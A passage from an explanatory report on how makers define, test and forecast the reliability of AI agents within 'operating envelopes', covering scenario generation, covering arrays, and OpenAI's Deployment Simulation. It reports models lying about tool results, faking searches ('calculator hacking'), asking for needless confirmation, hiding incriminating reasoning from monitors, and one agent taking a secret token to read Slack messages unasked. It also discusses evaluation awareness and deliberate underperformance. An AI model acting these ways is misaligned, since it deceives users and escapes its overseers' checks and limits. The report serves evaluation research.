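The method also requires that no request be labeled both inside and outside the envelope. Labeling requests by whether the agent solved them can break this rule, because agents often succeed and fail on the same task, as the repeated GAIA runs showed. The makers could label a request as inside only if the agent solves it in, say, nine out of ten attempts, but they would have to pay for ten attempts at every request. Even then, a developer couldn't tell what to type from a description like "requests with an affinity of at least 0.99".

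### Does an envelope defeat the purpose of a general agent?

People value a general agent because it accepts whatever they ask of it. A narrow envelope may lose much of that value, while an envelope wide enough for every request may not set any useful limits. In the earlier worked example, the agent succeeded on 92% of requests inside a narrow envelope, but only 15% of requests qualified. Hsu and colleagues describe a platform at the payments company Stripe that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. They conclude that a single profile for such a platform would be "too broad to bind anything".

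When a request falls outside its envelope, an agent can continue with fewer permissions while a person checks each change, instead of refusing. A narrow envelope therefore doesn't have to stop people from using the product. They lose only the makers' claim about how well the agent will do, which never had any support for such requests.

A broad claim about an agent can also be informative. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers call agents general on very different grounds. One agent handles objects in various indoor settings, another does similar tasks indoors and outdoors, and a third does web tasks such as travel and shopping. They propose a shared hierarchy of domains and tasks, with entries such as "web, travel, ticket booking", and would define an agent's generality as the region where its performance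 is consistently high. A broad claim in that form would cover many measured entries, and readers could see which entries had not been measured.

In practice this means writing a separate envelope for each use, which also follows from Khlaaf's argument. One product can have several envelopes. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* suggests creating specialised versions of its agent for frontend development, documentation and testing, each with its own instructions and tools. Each version could also have its own envelope and success rate.

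Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in financial services alone. Each use varies with the customers it serves, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of failure and the jurisdiction, and institutions have to write a separate envelope for each combination. At the $3.26 per task quoted earlier, 3,000 test runs for each of the 52 uses would cost about $510,000, before accounting for these variations. The makers would have to repeat at least some of the runs whenever the model changed.

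Each request also has to be matched to an envelope, and the match will sometimes be wrong. Users make matching harder by switching tasks mid-session, as they often did in the longer JetBrains sessions. A request to fix a bug and rewrite the documentation may fit neither the bug-fixing envelope nor the documentation one, even if the agent does both tasks well separately.

Hsu and colleagues reduce the work by splitting the claim. A platform gets one broad profile that covers only what its agents cannot do, such as reaching data outside their authorised context, and every agent on the platform inherits it. Each agent keeps its own narrow claims about the quality of its work. One breach of the shared limits invalidates the profile of every agent that relies on them, but the limits do give some protection when a request is one that nobody planned for. For requests like the many SWE-chat prompts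 that fitted no category, a limit on what the agent can do may be the only claim its makers can support.

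## How test cases are generated from an envelope

Every condition in an envelope yields at least two tests, one on each side of its boundary. The repository agent in the last section may receive at most five user messages, so its makers should test a session with five messages, where it should finish the job, and one with six, where it should stop and save its branch. If they do this for every condition, the tests cover the envelope, but the agent's pass rate won't predict its success rate in use, because nobody chose the tests to resemble what users send.

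### From rules to scenarios

Tuan and Sanyal's *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* works through the whole process for regulated industries. Their envelope has five parts. For an agent that looks for money laundering at a US financial technology company, it contains the following:

| Part | Compliance analyst |
| --- | --- |
| Permissions | Flag suspicious activity, file reports on it, file reports on large cash transactions, and escalate to a person. Approving loans and executing trades are excluded |
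| Domain scope | Money-laundering rules, identity checks and sanctions |
| Safety properties | Never tell customers about a suspicious activity report on them; always verify identity before account access |
| Governance rules | Named US regulations and official guidance |
| Autonomy level | L2: act alone within the limits, and escalate when unsure |

The autonomy scale runs from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent works alone and reports afterwards. An L1 agent needs approval for its plan. Tuan and Sanyal want more scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level, though they publish only one set of pass marks.

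They derive the envelope from an ontology, which is a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. The same ontology supplies the tests:

1. For each regulation, write one scenario where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should detect and reject a violation. If the rule has a numerical threshold, add cases just above and just below it.
2. For each business metric, write scenarios in which the agent has to calculate and interpret it.
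3. For each permitted action, write hostile scenarios, such as attempts to override the agent's instructions or talk it into skipping a check.
4. Remove duplicates.

For the rule that the agent must report cash transactions over $10,000, the algorithm might produce a $25,000 deposit, a request not to report such a deposit, and deposits of $9,999 and $10,001. Adding a deposit of exactly $10,000 would be sensible, because an agent that misreads "over" as "at least" would pass all the other tests.

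A regulation missing from the ontology gets no scenarios, and one scenario may not be enough for a regulation that is included. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent in the background without letting it make real decisions. It processed 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent would have passed a scenario about a listed person whose name has no accents, even though that scenario would have covered the regulation.

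### What the pilot covered

Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of having Claude Sonnet 4 write the scenarios. They gave the model either the agent's role and industry alone, a grid of five invented users (personas) and six kinds of scenario, eight passages of text from the ontology, or the structured ontology itself. They used each method for US fintech, insurance and healthcare, and for Vietnamese banking and insurance. Each method produced three suites of 30 scenarios in each of these five settings, for a total of 1,800.

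The researchers checked the suites against 125 requirements, 25 per setting, drawn from laws and regulations rather than from the ontology. They also planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions, such as a 30-day threshold for classifying overdue loans where the Vietnamese rule sets 10 days.

| What the model received | Requirements covered | Faults caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
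| Personas | 33% | 53% |
| Passages from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| Structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology covered more requirements than the personas (48.3% against 33.1%, p = 0.0006), and did so again when two other models wrote the scenarios. Its lead over the other two methods was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On this evidence, a company that already uses a plain prompt has little reason to build an ontology to improve coverage. The higher coverage also did not lead to a statistically significant improvement in fault detection.

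The pilot only partly tested the algorithm. A program that went through the ontology rule by rule would necessarily cover every rule. In the pilot, a model instead wrote 30 scenarios from a prompt, and the researchers withheld 30% of the ontology's rules to make the comparison fairer. Two scenarios for each of 25 requirements would make 50, not counting any for metrics or attacks.

The results for Vietnamese banking suggest that combining test suites written from text passages with suites written from an ontology is an easy way to improve coverage. An average passage suite covered about 14 of the 25 requirements, and three together covered 15, so repeating the method added little. Three ontology suites together covered 14. Each method produced tests the other missed, with identity checks and lending limits covered only by the passage suites and cash reporting only by the ontology suites.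 All six suites together would cover 18 requirements, or 72%.

All these figures depend on Claude Sonnet 4's judgement of which scenario tests which requirement, and independent experts did not check that judgement. Tuan also designed the ontology and the checklist, and founded the company that develops the platform.

### What a certificate can claim

The process is meant to end in a certificate that contains the envelope, the scenarios, the results, a verdict, the date, and a signature that ties them to one version of the agent. The verdict depends on the pass rate:

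- 95% or more: approved
- 80% to 95%: conditional, so a person must review the agent before deployment
- under 80%: rejected

Tuan and Sanyal call these thresholds illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%.

The verdict does not depend on coverage, so an agent could be approved after passing tests of only a few rules. To prevent this, Tuan and Sanyal separately require the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, which means at least 24 out of 25 requirements. The average ontology suite covered 12, so it could not support a valid certificate even if the agent passed every scenario.

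Suppose a company issued a certificate anyway, after a 95% pass rate on tests that cover 48.3% of the requirements. If we count all requirements equally and take the pass rate as the share of covered requirements that the agent meets, it meets at least 46% of all requirements (0.483 × 0.95). The total could be as high as 98% if it also meets all the untested ones. An accurate certificate would list the untested requirements by name, and the company would keep the agent away from work governed by them. The company can't ignore these requirements, because in the sanctions case Vietnamese law makes the bank liable for a missed match, not the vendor.

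The pass rate can mislead even where coverage is good. An agent that passes 29 of 30 scenarios is approved with a pass rate of 97%, but the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 15%. The one failure could also be serious, such as telling a suspect about a report to the authorities. It would be safer for any breach of a safety property to block approval, whatever the pass rate.

### Combinations of conditions

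Testing each rule separately can miss failures that occur only under a combination of conditions, but testing every combination is rarely affordable. Ten conditions with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Running each once would cost about $190,000 at the $3.26 per task quoted earlier.

Software testers use a much shorter list called a covering array. In the pairwise version, every pair of values from any two conditions appears in at least one test. Here are four conditions for the repository agent, all inside its envelope. They have 81 combinations, and nine tests cover every pair:

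| Test | Language | Request | Lines of code | User states the desired behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Python | Bug fix | 10,000 | At once |
| 2 | Python | Upgrade | 100,000 | When asked |
| 3 | Python | New tests | 300,000 | In a second message |
| 4 | TypeScript | Bug fix | 100,000 | In a second message |
| 5 | TypeScript | Upgrade | 300,000 | At once |
| 6 | TypeScript | New tests | 10,000 | When asked |
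| 7 | Both | Bug fix | 300,000 | When asked |
| 8 | Both | Upgrade | 10,000 | In a second message |
| 9 | Both | New tests | 100,000 | At once |

Any two values from different columns appear together in at least one row. But no row has a Python bug fix in a 300,000-line repository, which might be the company's most common request. If the agent fails only when those three values are combined, the nine tests won't reveal the failure.

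With ten conditions there are 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 405 to cover. One test covers 45 of them. The smallest possible array has 14 tests, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019). Those 14 tests can include at most 52% of the three-way combinations and 17% of the four-way ones. Covering more takes larger arrays, whose best known sizes Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, tabulated:

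| Combinations covered | Tests | Cost of one run each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every pair | 14 | $46 |
| Every three | 45 | $147 |
| Every four | 159 | $518 |
| Every five | 483 | $1,575 |
| Every six | 1,449 | $4,724 |
| All ten | 59,049 | $192,500 |

The right level of coverage depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, about 40% of failures depended on a single value and another 30% on a pair of values. Failures that depended on three or fewer values made up almost 90% of the total. Pairwise tests would have missed about 30% of that server's failures, unless they happened to include the larger combinations that caused them. NIST, the US standards institute, says that six-way coverage is enough to find all errors in most software packages.

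Those figures come from ordinary software, which usually fails every time the faulty combination occurs. An agent might fail only one time in five. A single run would then miss the problem 80% of the time, and the makers would need 14 runs of that test for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running each of the 14 pairwise tests 14 times would take 196 runs and cost about $640, which is still affordable.

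AI models may also fail in patterns that pairwise tests are poor at finding. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave models distorted photographs together with mistyped questions about them. It ran all 400 combinations of five image distortions and five text distortions, each at four strengths, and so identified which questions could fail. For two of the models, both from the Qwen family, more than a quarter of the questions that the model had answered correctly under each distortion alone failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed.

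They then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test:

| How the tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 43–44% |
| To cover every pair | 53–57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that had most often broken other models | about 80% |

A pairwise array spreads its tests evenly, but the failures were concentrated in particular combinations, so a simple guess about where to look did better. Learning the order from other models would take hundreds of thousands of runs from scratch, so it makes more sense for makers who already have results from their agent's previous version. The models tested were fairly small and answered questions about pictures, so the percentages probably won't carry over to agents. Still, the makers of the repository agent would benefit from adding some deliberately harsh combinations to their pairwise tests,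 such as the largest repository with the slowest test suite and a request that leaves out the desired behaviour.

Some combinations fall outside the envelope. If work on payment code requires a developer to be online, a test case with payment code and nobody online tests the fallback rather than the agent's success rate. Testers can exclude these combinations by listing constraints when they generate the array, usually with a tool such as ACTS or PICT. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists both among the established tools.

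### Sampling by likelihood

Each type of request makes up a third of the nine tests above, regardless of how often users send it, so the tests' average score misleads in the same way as a score from a benchmark with the wrong mix of tasks. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial tests of AI systems for this reason. They can cover an ODD completely, but their results are not valid statistics about it.

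Wiesbrock instead proposes attaching probabilities to the ODD and drawing the tests at random. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations, and nobody could estimate or maintain a separate probability for each one. So a domain expert first gives the shares of each condition's values separately, which takes only 20 numbers for the ten conditions because the third share follows from the other two. The expert then describes how the conditions depend on each other, using simple functions with a few parameters. An algorithm combines all this into a Bayesian network, a model that gives the probability of every combination.

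Dependencies between properties of requests can greatly change how many tests each combination should get. Suppose 60% of a company's requests concern Python and 30% concern large repositories. If these properties were independent, 18% of requests would concern Python in a large repository, or 90 tests in a sample of 500. But if the company's large repositories are mostly TypeScript, and only a fifth of the requests in them concern Python, the right share is 6%, or 30 tests.

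To create a test, the software first draws a value for each condition, such as "bug fix" and "100,000 to 300,000 lines", and then a specific number within each range, such as 212,000 lines. Testers still have to find or build a repository that fits. Wiesbrock's example is automatic trains, for which he models tracks, signals and weather. He recommends combining the method with simulation because suitable real data are expensive.

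Random sampling also tells the makers when they can stop. To estimate a failure rate *p* to within *d* either way, they need about

*n* = (*z* / *d*)² × *p*

tests, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If they expect a failure rate of 5% and want to know it to within one point, they need (1.96 / 0.01)² × 0.05, or about 1,920 tests.

The estimate is only as good as the probabilities behind it. Wiesbrock reports that in his earlier experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial ones. A railway has weather records and track maps to work from, though, while the makers of a new agent may have little more than guesses about what people will ask. (An operational profile from a similar product would help.)

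### Two suites with different purposes

Random samples and benchmarks matched to users' requests contain few rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one request in a thousand, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. The makers therefore need one suite that covers the envelope and another sampled to represent its users. The covering suite identifies failures and untested conditions, but its pass rate means very little. The success rate in the envelope's claim should come from the sampled suite. The makers should report the two sets of results separately, because a combined rate is hard to interpret unless they reweight the results.

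A coverage figure also depends on what the testers counted. Tuan and Sanyal count a requirement as covered if a model judges that a scenario tests it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) applies a stricter standard to the code of agent harnesses, under which existing tests must exercise every outcome of a decision. Only 15 of 30 policy guards, which check whether something is allowed, met this standard. A guard that has only ever allowed things in testing may fail to block what it should. In *PROBE* (2026), coverage is the share of 20 policies that an agent breaks at least once in 50 test conversations, so a high figure means that the tests are good at exposing violations and that the agent breaks many of the policies.

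Larger test budgets usually widen coverage, but *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents' tool calls, concludes that complete coverage can't be achieved in practice. Complete coverage of a written envelope is more achievable because its list of conditions is finite, but conditions missing from the list can still go untested. The compliance analyst's envelope has no line on how people phrase their requests, so the algorithm doesn't have to generate vague ones. The pilot's judge gave the ontology scenarios 4.77 out of 5 for how specific they were to their industry, but nobody measured whether a bank's staff would write that way. A model that writes tests from a rulebook may well produce tidier requests than people do, and the makers can check by comparing them with real conversations.

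## How past user traffic predicts behaviour after release

An operating envelope deals with unfamiliar inputs by excluding them. A company whose product already has users can also run the new model on a random sample of their past requests. A large enough sample will contain each common kind of request in roughly the right proportion, including kinds nobody thought to name, so the company doesn't need to sort requests into types or estimate their shares.

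OpenAI uses past user traffic to predict how a model will behave before releasing it, and calls the method Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what later happened in ChatGPT. The forecasts cover how often a model misbehaves, for example by lying about what a tool returned, but not how often it completes a task. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method could in principle estimate any property of a model in use. But to forecast a success rate, someone would have to judge whether each answer was good, and real requests rarely come with tests.

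### The five steps

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
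4. The researchers settle on a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders count the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a recipe, got one, and then asked how many calories it had. GPT-5.4 would receive the first request, GPT-5.2's recipe and the question about calories, and would write its own answer.

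Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify users. The conversations cover four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all in versions that reason before they answer. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest concern honesty, including "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

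The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but Williams and colleagues made the GPT-5.4 forecast without knowing the outcome. They registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new figures on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### Hits and misses in the GPT-5.4 forecast

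These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

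The forecast correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. For calculator hacking, it predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled and was 21 times the forecast, or 352 cases per million responses instead of 17. Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, which means estimating 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. OpenAI acknowledges that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

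The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", past conversations that the company selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. These cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%).

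That gap is a little misleading. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concern extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the prompts could not predict any change. Without extremist content, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the challenging prompts score seven out of ten. The three excluded cases still count somewhat in the simulation's favour, because a test that never registers a failure is a poor forecasting tool, but the evidence from the other ten is thin. Only four of the 13 changes were part of the blind forecast.

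The second method was to assume that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this method, but it didn't. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, though its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

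Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so developers can't limit the method to the cases where it does well. They could instead act only on forecasts that are far from the old rate. Eight behaviours had such forecasts for GPT-5.4, and five of them moved in the predicted direction while three moved in the opposite direction.

Comparing a simulation of the old model with a simulation of the new one works better, because faults that affect both simulations partly cancel out. The 12 correct directions came from such comparisons. For a release decision, "about twice as often as the current model" is therefore a more trustworthy forecast than "25 in 100,000".

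The researchers also registered a prediction that the simulation would estimate rates better than the challenging prompts would. The final result supports it (p = 0.047), but they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count the prediction as confirmed.

The audit for new misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. They consider this limited evidence because calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour.

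### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users send different requests to the new model, or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. This second simulation has the right requests but still has simulated surroundings, so the error splits into two factors:

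forecast / actual = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / actual)

The first factor is the effect of changed requests, and the second is the effect of imperfect surroundings. If the forecast is 8, the second simulation gives 10, and the actual rate is 30, the factors are 0.8 and 0.33, and most of the error comes from the surroundings. The two factors can also cancel, in which case an accurate forecast may be partly luck.

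For GPT-5.4, the surroundings accounted for most of the largest errors. With perfect surroundings, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the models through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. This fits the earlier evidence that an agent's results depend on its harness and surroundings as well as its task.

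The finding helps makers, who can improve their own simulator more easily than they can predict what their users will do. But it may not apply to a very different product, because the four models were closely related and ran in the same chat service, so people had little reason to change what they asked.

OpenAI later ran into a problem with the fifth step. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI explains that it had changed the simulation too much to check its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the median error was 1.5, even with the right requests. A company that improves its simulator should probably keep each old version until it has scored that version's forecasts.

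### Variation within one deployment

A model's failure rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between models. The rate varied more between models only for the behaviours with the largest variation, roughly the top quarter. The cause is unclear, because OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods.

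Because traffic changes over time, a simple before-and-after comparison is risky. If a company releases a new agent in September, just as its busiest customers return from holiday, a rise in failures may have little to do with the agent. Running both versions on the same requests avoids this problem. An envelope's success rate should also be reported with the dates of the requests used to measure it.

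The researchers had sampled from long periods to get broad coverage. They now think that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it can spoil a test even when the content is perfectly realistic. Suppose a benchmark had exactly the right mix of requests, as vague and as difficult as the real ones. If the agent took more care whenever it recognised a test, its measured success rate on every type of request would still be too high. Reweighting couldn't correct this, because it changes only the mix of requests, which would already be right. Narrowing the envelope wouldn't help either, since the agent would recognise those tests too.

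The error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it has realised that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform when the test measures its abilities.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation or run and classified it as real use or a test. A monitor checked whether the original model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

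| Source | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

(Scheming means pursuing unintended goals covertly, reward hacking means exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task, and MonorepoBench is a private OpenAI coding benchmark.)

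The classifying model seems to have recognised most of the tests by their format. It picked up on exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so while working, or may do so without behaving differently. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning a test had little effect on what models did, and Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a difference of more than 1% in compliance in only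 five of 25 models.

Metagaming may distort tests of ability less than tests of behaviour. Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate how strongly metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 9 on SWE-bench, compared with 51 on the tests for scheming and 73 on those for reward hacking. Because the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, its ratings can't establish cause, but they suggest that metagaming distorts coding scores less than it distorts claims about good conduct. The least reliable claim in an operating envelope is probably that the agent won't exceed its permissions, if the only evidence is that it behaved well in tests.

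Evaluators already face this problem. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found so much evaluation awareness in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that evaluation awareness had already prevented an outside assessment of an Anthropic model's alignment, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

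The ChatGPT comparison was an easy case for the simulation because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations an older model began, and it might notice the difference. After Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine of the last messages in conversations that other models had written, the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how much the conversations looked like tests.

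Other developers can use the same kind of comparison to check whether their tests are realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested during its developers' safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests where users try to talk the model out of its rules. Beam sometimes remarked on such attempts, and its developers think these remarks may be useful.

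### Coding agents and simulated tools

A chat model can often answer an old message without interacting with any other system. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, online services and the agent's earlier actions. Recreating all of these conditions exactly may be impossible, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the researchers are trying to forecast.

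Williams and colleagues had another model play the part of the tools. When the agent calls a tool, this simulator writes a plausible result, with help from four sources:

- the original run, so that an identical call gets an identical result, including any outage
- the repository as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
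- read-only access to network services

They tried this on roughly 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 repeated the last part of each run with simulated tools. GPT-5.4 then compared the original and simulated versions, in random order, and picked one as real. Without the four sources, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

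This judge couldn't tell the difference, but a simulated result can look real and still be wrong. If the simulator returns a pass for a test that would have failed, the agent will stop too early and the record will look normal. The researchers also sampled only runs for which they had the complete code, which are presumably the easiest to reconstruct. In OpenAI's next two system cards, the judge was the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose the simulated version about 42% of the time.

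Failure rates provide a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding work with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error. OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use inside the company showed increases of similar size. This is encouraging, but some of the sampled runs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast used more recent requests than would normally be available.

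OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most recent example. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each reran the final part of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

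There is reason to doubt that Astra is twice as safe, because its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. By this measure, the simulation was much less convincing here than in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives this measure less weight than the 42.6% win rate, because several models produced the original traffic. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but this can't rule out awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

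The other reason is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers normally can't see users' conversations with a company's models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their chats.

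WildChat predicted failure rates better than its age would suggest. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 of its conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last response, and compared the failure rates with real ones. The forecasts were within a factor of 11 for 95% of the combinations of model and behaviour. This margin is wide, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts could still distinguish rare failures from common ones. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

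Errors were about 37 times larger on the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents than on the others. These six include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. A few enormous misses probably account for most of the difference, since so many of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11, but a forecaster can't tell in advance which forecasts will miss that badly. WildChat has few conversations that resemble an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

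Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether the model knew that a statement was false. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the honesty-related categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

For coding agents, SWE-chat would be a more natural starting point than WildChat. Its sessions come from public repositories, so a researcher could often restore the code to its state at the time of the session. But someone would first have to compare forecasts based on SWE-chat with real failure rates, as OpenAI did for WildChat, and only a company with private logs can do that.

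### Uses and users missing from the logs

A new product has no past traffic. The developers of the repository agent described earlier could use requests from a similar product or from the company's bug tracker, but people may write differently to an agent than to a colleague. They could also start with a small release under tight permissions and collect requests there. Until they have enough requests, a written envelope is the only one of the two methods they can use.

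Where logs exist, they record what people asked the old agent to do. Someone who knows that an agent can't handle a database migration won't ask for one, but may start to when a better version arrives. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the forecasting method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. The makers most need a forecast when the improvement is large.

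The method also simulates only one response at a time, so it can't capture how users would react to that response. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the ChatGPT forecasts. It might matter more for coding agents, since so many of the user messages in SWE-chat correct the agent.

For the ChatGPT study, OpenAI excluded business customers on its Enterprise plan, developers who reach the models through their own software, Codex users, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. These exclusions probably remove most of the people likely to use a repository agent. The Codex study doesn't fill the gap, because OpenAI's own employees are unusual users, and OpenAI warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

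The method also misses rare failures, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Even that may be optimistic for a sample of 200,000, since by the 3/*n* rule, finding no failures in the sample only rules out rates above about 1 in 67,000. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for it in the calculation, but that requires some idea of where the failures are.

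Outsiders mostly have to trust a developer's forecasts, because the best data are private. But a company that uses an agent has its own logs and can rerun past requests whenever the developer offers a new version. If it also sorts those requests by the conditions in its envelope, it can estimate what share fall inside the envelope and how often the agent fails inside and outside it.

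## How a running agent checks whether a request is inside its envelope

A gate collects the facts that the envelope's conditions refer to, checks whether the conditions hold, and starts a fallback if they don't. Even a fairly accurate gate turns away some work that the agent would have done well, so the makers have to decide how much lost work to accept for each failure prevented.

### From request to decision

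When the repository agent described earlier receives the message "Login is broken again, please fix", the harness first counts the lines of code, tries to run the tests, compares the agent's tools with the approved list and reads the settings of its access token. These checks come first because they take little compute and need no judgement. In this repository the test suite hasn't run since spring, so the trial run fails and the gate passes the request to a person.

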